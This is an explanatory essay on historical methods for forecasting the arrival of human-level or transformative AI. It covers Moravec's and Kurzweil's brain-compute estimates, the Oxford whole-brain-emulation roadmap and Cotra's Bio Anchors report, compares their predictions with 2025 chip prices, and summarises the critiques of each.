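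## Moravec, Kurzweil and the Oxford roadmap: dating machine intelligence by hardware

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that once computers were fast enough, programs could do the brain's work in their own way, without a map of its wiring. He therefore estimated how much computing power that work takes and extended price trends to the year when it would be cheap. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar forecasts. Sandberg and Bostrom's Oxford roadmap used the same kind of trend to estimate a date for whole-brain emulation, which requires such a map.

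### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, noted that the retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. It renews them about ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so the retina's work takes

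1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. Multiplying the retina's estimated computing rate by that factor gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Even the integrate-and-fire model, the point-neuron model that needs the least computation, takes about 5,000 operations per second. Moravec acknowledged that his figure was probably too low to simulate a real neuron. He assumed that efficient programs would instead reproduce the combined output of about a thousand neurons at a time.

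The step from retina to brain is the weakest. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had scaled up by neuron count for his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, and reached only 10¹³. He later switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. In a published exchange about the 1998 paper, Anders Sandberg replied that the retina is flat and highly optimised, and may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He preferred to scale by neuron count and concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too low. Scaling by neuron count would actually lower the figure, because the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, a smaller multiplier than volume gives. Sandberg's separate estimate, based on spikes passing between groups of cortical neurons, was higher than Moravec's, at 10¹⁶.

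Moravec answered that the evolutionary burden of neural tissue depends on its volume, so natural selection should maximise the computation in each cubic millimetre, whether one large neuron or several small ones perform it. He admitted that the retina might do more or less computing per unit of volume than the average brain region.

Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined positions as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would have. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction, and if his brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

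### From a rate to a year

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and Moravec expected their successors to pass that speed within a decade. He didn't expect anyone to use them for AI. He saw no point in using a scarce $20 million machine to produce a single artificial human while real people were plentiful and cheap. He therefore based his date for human-like machines on when the necessary computer would cost about $1,000.

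Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. An AI researcher's computer ran at about 500 MIPS in 1998, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take 17 to 18 doublings. That would happen by 2016 if capacity doubled every 12 months, by 2024 if it doubled every 18 months and by 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec expected home computers to reach that level "before 2030", which left some room for the trend to slow.

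Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s. In 1974 he put the requirement at 10¹² operations per second and thought an Apollo-scale project could reach it in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new microprocessors. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he wrote that human equivalence was possible "perhaps by the next decade". Nobody funded an Apollo-scale project. In his 1988 book he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ operations per second by 2020 or 2030. By 1998 he had made the target 100 times harder, requiring ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, but his forecast date hardly moved because computing costs had begun to fall faster.

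Moravec inferred from the field's history that hardware set the pace of AI. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers' computers stayed at about 1 MIPS because spending per machine fell as fast as the price of computing. He argued that the field stood still for those thirty years and revived once its computers improved.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that computing power set the pace of AI. If it did, he argued, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. He also noted that many AI researchers had avoided the fields Moravec used as examples, such as chess and speech recognition, because they thought computing power limited progress there. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge their programs contained.

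Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20, and ten researchers with supercomputers would have it in year 14. But he doubted that so few people could do enough trial and error by then, conceding that AI needs many experiments as well as computing power. He added that Microsoft or another company might give its researchers far more computing power, which would speed up the work somewhat.

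### Kurzweil's separate dates

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing rate at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, expected a personal "neural computer" to reach that rate in 2012. He assumed that the number of computing elements and their speed would each double every 18 months, so total power would quadruple in that time.

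In his 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil kept the same brain estimate but moved the date for a $1,000 machine, giving "around the year 2023" in one passage and around 2020 in another. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated the computing needed to reproduce what brain regions do without simulating each neuron. Moravec's estimate for the retina and a model of how people locate sounds both implied about 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum implied 10¹⁵. Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ as a cautious figure. He thought copying a particular person's mind might take 10¹⁹.

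A timeline in the German magazine Computerwoche separates his hardware date from his dates for what computers would do:

| Year | Kurzweil's forecast |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second |
| 2025 | Computers can simulate the entire human brain |
| 2030 | Machine intelligence matches human intelligence |
| 2045 | The singularity, when progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow |

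He gave Forbes the same 2020 date, according to Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005). AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* adds a forecast that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, conversing as convincingly as a person.

Kurzweil left a gap between the dates to allow time for software, because he considered hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected most of the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, eventually with blood-cell-sized robots that would scan it from inside. The 2001 essay describes a second route, which was to train large neural networks to understand language and then have them read all of the world's literature. He expected computers to read with understanding by the 2010s.

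Kurzweil argued that errors in his brain estimate hardly mattered because computing power was growing so fast. In his 2005 book he calculated that an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the singularity by only about eight years. That figure depended on his belief that growth was speeding up. He had told readers of Scientific American that the doubling time had fallen from three years to two and then to one. At one doubling every 1.7 years, the recent rate for AI chips, a thousandfold increase takes 17 years.

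### How far the brain estimates differ

Sandberg and Bostrom collected about a dozen earlier estimates of the brain's computing rate. Most lie between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, a gap that hardware doubling in speed every 1.7 years would take more than 22 years to cross. Ralph Merkle obtained 10¹² to 10¹⁴ from the retina but 2 × 10¹⁵ from the energy available for nerve signals. Other authors reached 10²³ by counting individual proteins, or 10²⁸ by counting the states of microtubules inside cells. Bostrom had counted synapses and spikes and reached 10¹⁷. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he combined such estimates with hardware trends to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

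Later estimates in the 2010s did not settle the matter. Dettmers (2015) compared the brain's signalling with deep learning, estimated the brain's computing power and concluded that a singularity was unlikely this century. In the same year, *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) proposed comparing brains and computers by how quickly they move information between their parts. This measure accounts for the communication bottleneck that slows large brain simulations. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the methods again in 2020.

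### The Oxford roadmap

For each level of biological detail, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the first year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power to run an emulation in real time. They used two trends in performance per dollar, which rose tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for commodity computers.

| Level of detail | Computing demand | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, commodity trend |
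|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2019 | 2042 |
| Detailed neurons | 10²² FLOP/s | 2033 | 2068 |

The roadmap's figure for spiking neurons appears to contain an error. It assumes 10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP per connection at each step and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Correcting the figure would delay the spiking-neuron dates by about four to six years. With a budget of $1 billion, the supercomputer dates would come 11 years earlier and the commodity dates 19 years earlier.

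These are the earliest possible years, since scanning or understanding might take longer. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that money can buy more microscopes or processors but does less to speed up scientific understanding. If understanding came last, enough computing power would already exist, and researchers might move quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating humans. Increasingly complex animal emulations would appear before human ones if computing power came last.

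The Oxford roadmap guessed that computing power and funding for scanning were the most likely limits. It was right about scanning costs. Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million to image a mouse brain and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. But the roadmap underestimated the difficulty of understanding nervous systems, which has held back even the simulated worm.

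Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, built this dependence into the forecast:

emulation date = the latest of the dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience

Sandberg drew the dates for hardware, neuroscience and scanning at random 100,000 times from ranges he considered reasonable. Among the scenarios that succeeded, the median date was 2064, and only 2.4 percent came before 2040. Hardware arrived last in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. With a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience arrived last most often, in 51 percent. Sandberg said that the inputs were largely his own guesses, so the percentages are weak evidence. The formula is still better than a hardware trend alone, because cheaper computers cannot bring the date forward when neuroscience or scanning arrives last.

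### Hardware dates against 2025 prices

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, is a common standard for judging these forecasts. The research organisation Epoch AI put the chip's price at $26,000 in 2025. Epoch's figures imply a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a low precision that suits neural networks. That is 3.8 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000.

The table compares this rate with each forecast. The last column assumes that performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, as it has since 2023.

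| Forecast | Target | Year given | What the budget bought in 2025 | Year at the recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $10,000 | 2020–2030 | 38 times the target | Already met |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | Before 2030 | 38% | 2027 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | About 2023 | 0.2% | 2040 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | About 2020 | 0.4% | 2039 |
| Roadmap, groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ for $1 million | 2008–2023 | 38 times the target | Already met |
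| Roadmap, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ for $1 million | 2019–2042 | 4% | 2033 |
| Roadmap, detailed neurons | 10²² for $1 million | 2033–2068 | 0.0004% | 2056 |

Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. The P100, a 2016 chip, already met the target he set in 1988, and the one he set in 1998 is likely to be met on time if the recent trend continues. Adjusting for inflation would bring the H100 to about three quarters of the 1998 target, since his dollars were worth about twice as much as 2025 dollars. Google's TPU v6e has already passed that target, with about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000, but this figure is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not a price available to home users.

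This comparison favors the chips because the prices exclude the rest of the computer, and because Moravec counted the instructions of a general-purpose processor, whereas an H100 reaches its peak speed only on the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use. He also had a home computer in mind, but a twenty-sixth of an H100 can't be bought on its own.

Kurzweil's dates for a $1,000 machine look about 17 to 19 years too early. His 1992 forecast, which gave 2012, was worse, since $1,000 still bought only a five-hundredth of the required rate thirteen years after that date. His supercomputer forecast was much better. He expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia was close to that rate in 2012. Supercomputer speed grew faster than price-performance because buyers also spent more and added processors.

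One of the roadmap's two trends was too fast and the other too slow. At the recent rate, the dates for spiking and detailed neurons fall between the dates those trends gave, so the range was still useful.

### When the abilities arrived

Moravec expected cheap hardware to arrive before machines with the full range of human abilities. He compared human skills to a landscape that rising computing power was gradually flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand–eye coordination on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half-century, or by about 2050.

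AI that can hold a conversation, write software and prove new theorems therefore arrived well before that date. The predicted order was partly wrong, since conversation was supposed to be among the last skills machines would master, yet robots still trail people in dexterity. Moravec had expected commercial robots to drive progress, because robots cannot leave the difficult work of seeing and handling things to a human user.

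Kurzweil's forecast of brain simulation by 2025 came true only in neuron count. Fudan University had simulated 86 billion simple neurons by then, but no simulation reproduces what a human brain does. His forecast of human-level AI is not yet due. *The Singularity is Nearer* keeps the date of 2029, and progress up to 2026 makes that date look far more reasonable than it did to most of his critics.

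If Kurzweil's 2029 forecast proves right, it will not be for the main reason he gave. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes the forecast as depending on researchers having reverse engineered the human brain, which they are nowhere near doing. Today's systems came from his second route, neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. They arrived when $1,000 bought less than one percent of the computing power he had thought necessary.

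Sandberg and Bostrom's Oxford roadmap concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if detailed neuron models are enough. That forecast remains open. The roadmap gave no date for AI but listed it among the technologies that might overtake emulation, and AI has since done so.

### Causal model or coincidence

Highly capable AI appeared in the 2020s, the decade in which Moravec expected brain-scale computing to become cheap. He was right about several of the causes. He argued that AI needed vastly more computing power, while many of his colleagues thought that existing computers were fast enough and that AI was waiting for new theories. He also argued that learning from examples would replace hand-written rules as programs grew. He predicted that developers would train programs on large central computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, and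 then copy the results to many smaller machines, much as companies do now.

Moravec chose the 2020s for a different reason. He thought AI would have to wait for $1,000 machines because nobody would devote expensive computers to it. Instead, companies spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 alone, according to Epoch's figures. Those chips had a combined peak of around 5 × 10²¹ operations per second, enough for 50 million brains by Moravec's estimate.

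Without the $1,000 condition, Moravec's model gives a much earlier date. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the Roadrunner supercomputer cost about $100 million in 2008 and ran at a petaflop. At that price, 10¹⁴ operations per second cost about $10 million, half the price of the supercomputer that Moravec thought too valuable to use for AI. No human-like machine followed. Moravec could reply that nobody tried, as he had predicted, so the absence of such a machine does not settle whether the hardware was sufficient. But it does mean that the arrival of AI depended on when companies chose to spend heavily and on what they had learned to do with the money, neither of which can be predicted from a price trend for home computers.

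Software improved much faster than hardware became cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of a given level of performance on AI benchmarks had fallen five- to tenfold a year. AI chip performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year, which, measured in doublings, accounts for only 17 to 25 percent of that fall. The rest must have other causes, such as better algorithms, smaller models or lower profit margins.

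Hardware still matters despite this evidence, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on large computers. Faster chips may therefore have contributed more than their price alone suggests. Moravec's broad claim that AI advances as researchers gain access to more computing power looks sound, but the match between his $1,000 date and the arrival of capable AI looks mostly like luck.

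Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second is for running a finished mind and leaves out the computing needed to create one. Hanson identified this omission in 1998, when he asked Moravec how many trials AI would need, what each would cost, and how the rate of successful trials would depend on the number of researchers and the speed of their computers.

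## Cotra's Bio Anchors: from brain compute to a date for transformative AI

Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate the computation needed for training, which Moravec had left out. She was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation and major funder of AI safety research. It asked her in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Biological Anchors* (2022). That September she posted *Draft report on AI timelines* for comment, and readers came to call it Bio Anchors.

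Cotra tried to predict the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then when a developer could afford that much. In its visual guide to the forecast, Epoch AI explains that the method treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress, which gives forecasters something concrete to measure.

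### From the brain's computing rate to a training run

The calculation starts with an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague, of the computing rate needed to match the brain. He estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that each receives a spike 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ spike arrivals a second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival, which gives a range of 10¹³ to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith compared this range with estimates from other methods, including one that scales up from the retina, and judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough. His figure is ten times Moravec's and a twentieth of Kurzweil's 2001 figure.

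Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied Carlsmith's figure by ten because she expected the networks of 2020 to be less efficient than brains. Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, had found that human technologies typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. With the tenfold increase, her transformative model needs about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", a second of experience at human speed.

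She then estimated how many parameters the model would have. Parameters are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, and she thought that 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would match human speed. These ranges give 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

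Running such a model for a second costs 10¹⁶ FLOP. Training it costs far more, because the model must practise on an enormous number of examples:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points needed to train a model grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. A model ten times as large therefore needs about six times as many data points. It also takes ten times as much computation to run on each one, so training it takes about 60 times as much computation.

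### The task horizon

The middle term of the formula, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience a model needs before it is possible to tell whether a change to the model helped. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, or roughly every second, but one learning a new profession might have to practise for months before anyone could judge the result.

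The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought models trained over short horizons could do a lot of valuable work, such as answering customer calls, writing routine code and booking appointments. But transformative AI might need to learn complex new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability evolution had selected for over whole human lifetimes. Developers might shorten the horizon by using human feedback or splitting long tasks into parts. Skills learned from predicting text might also carry over to longer tasks.

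In one simple model, a fraction q of the training data goes to one-second tasks, the same fraction of the remainder to ten-second tasks, and so on up to tasks of 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. Because training compute is proportional to the horizon, lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 increases the compute required about 150,000-fold.

With a horizon of 8.8 hours, the middle of Cotra's medium range, each data point takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Her median estimate for that range, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, implies around 10¹⁴ data points, or 100 billion years of experience. She estimated that GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had trained on about 100 billion seconds of experience.

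### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and treated each as a separate hypothesis. She added three compute anchors based on other biological quantities and gave each of the six hypotheses a probability.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
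| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter for each byte of the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

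For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the billion seconds a person takes to reach peak productivity, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models need far more data than a child does and partly because evolution may give babies a head start. She also thought some company would already have profited from a small training run if one were enough, so she ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, and gave less weight to values up to 10²⁷. This raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

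The genome holds about 750 million bytes. A model with 750 million parameters would need far less data than one with 3 × 10¹⁴, even if each data point took years. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a small model, since each parameter would have to be used in millions of operations at every step. She found the genome anchor more plausible as a rough guide to how much a model must learn over long horizons.

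The evolution anchor estimates the total computation done by animal nervous systems since the first neurons appeared, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had about as much brainpower as a nematode, at 10,000 FLOP/s, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thought researchers could probably succeed with much less, because natural selection did not minimise computation.

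The three anchors that require the least compute together have 35 percent of the weight, and adding the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65 percent. The combined median therefore falls close to the medium-horizon anchor.

### From a cost to a date

Three trends determine when a developer could afford 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every 2.5 years until it reached one percent of the largest national economy. She also expected FLOP per dollar to double every 2.5 years. She assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and capped the total improvement by 2100. For the medium-horizon anchor, she used a halving time of two years and a thousandfold cap.

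A rough calculation for 2045 shows how these assumptions combine. Spending would have doubled eight times since 2025, to $256 billion. A dollar bought about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and would buy about a thousand times as much after ten doublings, so the budget would buy 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Algorithmic progress would have reached its thousandfold limit, making this equivalent to 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is the medium-horizon median.

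With all the anchors included, the model reached a 50 percent chance of transformative AI near 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median earlier, to 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion, not to events in the world.

### Davidson's extension and Crox's report card

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the model in 2023 to include AI's effect on its own development. In his version, AI can do more kinds of work as effective compute grows. Some of that work is research on algorithms and chips, which makes effective compute grow faster. His central estimate was that full automation of the economy would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and that automating a fifth of it would take 10³² FLOP. Alexander (2026) reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the extension moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

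In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Alexander used this comparison to explain why the Bio Anchors forecast now looks too late. By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with a threefold gain from better algorithms.

The number 3.6 appears twice here, once as the total that the forecasters expected and once as Epoch's figure for physical compute alone. The first use is probably a mistake. Crox put Davidson's total at about 2.5. Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending and price-performance would each grow 1.32-fold a year and algorithms would improve 1.41-fold, which also multiplies to about 2.5.

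| Yearly growth | Davidson's model, according to Crox | Epoch's data, according to Crox | Epoch's data, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1.9 | 4–5 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | About 1.3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | About 12 | 10.7 |

Crox broke down the growth in physical compute further. Spending on training rose about 2.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.35- to 1.6-fold, for combined growth of 3.4- to 4-fold a year. Longer training runs may explain why Epoch's headline figure is higher. Alexander counts them separately, and the earlier forecasters had ignored them.

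The centre of Cotra's estimates is roughly 10¹² times GPT-3's training compute, which Alexander rounds to 10²³ FLOP. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing that gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ g years.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow 10¹²-fold | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |
| 12 | 11.1 | 2031 |

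These dates are illustrations, since no one expects the rates to stay constant. Crox thought growth in physical compute would slow around 2030, when a single company's data centres would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But the dates show how strongly the forecast depends on the growth rate. The 2.5-fold rate reproduces Cotra's median, while the 3.6-fold rate gives a date about eight years earlier.

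Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. Using Epoch's growth rates alone moved full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the computation required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP would have moved the date to 2032 even with the old growth rates. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and Crox's range of scenarios averaged 2030, which Alexander reports as the result of putting in Epoch's numbers.

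To get the lower requirement, Crox estimated that the AI of 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's assumptions to calculate how much more computation full automation would take. He acknowledged that the 2.5 percent figure was hard to support with data. This guess about current abilities therefore explains at least as much of the revision as faster growth does.

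### Why an old image-recognition task misled

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it could classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, as accurately as AlexNet had in 2012. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. According to the fitted trend, the computation needed halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement per year.

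Cotra assumed slower progress than this for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test such as ImageNet, but nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, because no such model existed. The argument was reasonable, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction. Even so, the study's own rate would have closed only about a third of the gap, measured in doublings, between her 1.3-fold estimate and the later threefold one.

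Most of the error came from the choice of task. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress differs tenfold between easy and hard tasks. On an easy task, researchers have already found most of the large savings. Matching a 2012 network was easy by 2019, while the most advanced models still had much room to improve.

The size of the training run also matters, because some methods improve efficiency much more in large runs than in small ones. AlexNet took only about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that, for language models trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months, compared with a usual estimate of 8 months. Almost all of that gain came from the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

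*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of the newer estimates, which imply that the computation needed halves every six to eight months, though they don't all measure the same thing. Gundlach and colleagues inferred their threefold yearly gain from the falling price of running models, whereas Bio Anchors depends on the falling cost of training them. Epoch AI points out that what people call algorithmic progress also includes better training data. The threefold figure is much better supported than Cotra's, but it is still uncertain.

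The limit on total improvement added as much error to the forecast as the slow rate did. Cotra allowed a thousandfold gain by 2100 for the medium horizon. At threefold a year, the field would reach that limit in a little over six years, or by about the end of 2026. Correcting the growth rate but not the limit would have missed much of the effect of faster improvement.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

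Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2021 that biological quantities do not constrain AI. The computation a task needs depends on the method, he reasoned, and AI developers do not use the methods of brains or evolution, so the amount of computation nature used is a poor guide to how much developers will need. He also expected new approaches that would not fit a steady rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander compares this to the airplane, which engineers could build in 1920 but not in 1900, for reasons that had little to do with a trend in efficiency.

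Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive well before 2050. According to Alexander's 2022 review, when Yudkowsky reluctantly reasoned from biology, he said Moravec had gone wrong by ignoring training. He thought the right comparison for training lay somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and a human childhood, in which an intelligent mind learns as much as it can from its data.

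Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. He wrote that she had not claimed that developers would build transformative AI by the route her calculation describes, or that the calculation settled the date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised but found the method useful for setting rough limits on the date.

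Karnofsky's defence justifies the model's late limit better than its early one. If developers could afford a costly, unimaginative method by some year, transformative AI will probably exist by then, because they may also find a cheaper method. Nothing since 2020 has weakened that argument. But the model also gave people a reason not to expect AI soon. Alexander notes that it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

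Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. His reason has less support so far, because AI companies achieved most of the progress after 2020 by making transformer models larger and training them better, which is the kind of progress Cotra's model describes. One critic of Alexander's retrospective disagrees, citing models that spend more computation on reasoning before they answer. These models improved a great deal without a matching increase in training compute, so the critic counts them as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Another commenter replied that the extra reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person, which limits how far it can replace training. Alexander dates the shift to longer reasoning to around 2024 and considers it real but too small to explain Cotra's error.

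### How far a few inputs can move the date

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. If they do, the world will eventually have enough computing power to meet any target, even the evolution anchor. Alexander replied that the model was still useful because it calculated when that would happen. He gave more weight to a point nostalgebraist made almost in passing, that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers.

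Other forecasters have changed the model's inputs and got very different dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, kept Cotra's growth assumptions but lowered her estimate of the training compute required, and got a median of about 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research changed several inputs and got 2036. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters about hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Combining their answers with Cotra's training requirements moves her median from about 2050 to about 2090.

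The tournament's spending forecasts have already proved too low. Even the highest put the largest training run of 2025 at about $70 million, while Epoch estimates that GPT-4 cost around $50 million to train in 2022. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was probably too high, but it fit the data-centre boom much better.

Hobbhahn also criticised Cotra for using single values for price trends and algorithmic progress. Cotra gave the training requirement a probability distribution covering many orders of magnitude, but anyone running the model had to pick one growth rate. The resulting curve appeared to include all the main uncertainties but left out uncertainty about the growth rate, which mattered most. A range of growth rates from 2.5-fold to tenfold would have given a substantial probability to dates in the early 2030s.

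### Whether one corrected input vindicates the method

Alexander concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. The table of constant growth rates partly supports this. Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year raises total growth from 2.5-fold to 5.8-fold and shortens the time to the crossing from 30 years to 16. The resulting date of 2036 is a large improvement, but still later than many forecasters now expect.

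His critics replied that this gives the method too much credit. Yudkowsky argued that if the same model can produce a date of 2030 or 2050, people choose the inputs that match what they already believe. Kokotajlo answered that experimenting with Cotra's spreadsheet had changed his intuitions. Both can be right, since someone can use a model to work out the consequences of a belief without learning whether the belief is true.

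Another commenter suggested that social pressure had determined Cotra's date in advance, and that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little choice about the rate, because Hernandez and Brown's study was the only good measurement available. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision had shortened her timeline through about five other changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. The revision shows that reasonable inputs could have given an earlier date in 2020, but it is not evidence that pressure influenced her choice.

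The critic also objected to averaging the anchors, which cancels random errors only if each estimate has some connection to the right answer. The critic argued that the total computation of hundreds of millions of years' worth of worms has none, and that including it should make readers doubt the other anchors too. The extreme anchors do cancel out in the median, which is why Alexander thinks they did no harm. But they also made the forecast look as if several independent methods supported it, when every anchor except evolution depends on the brain's computing rate.

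### What the anchors contributed

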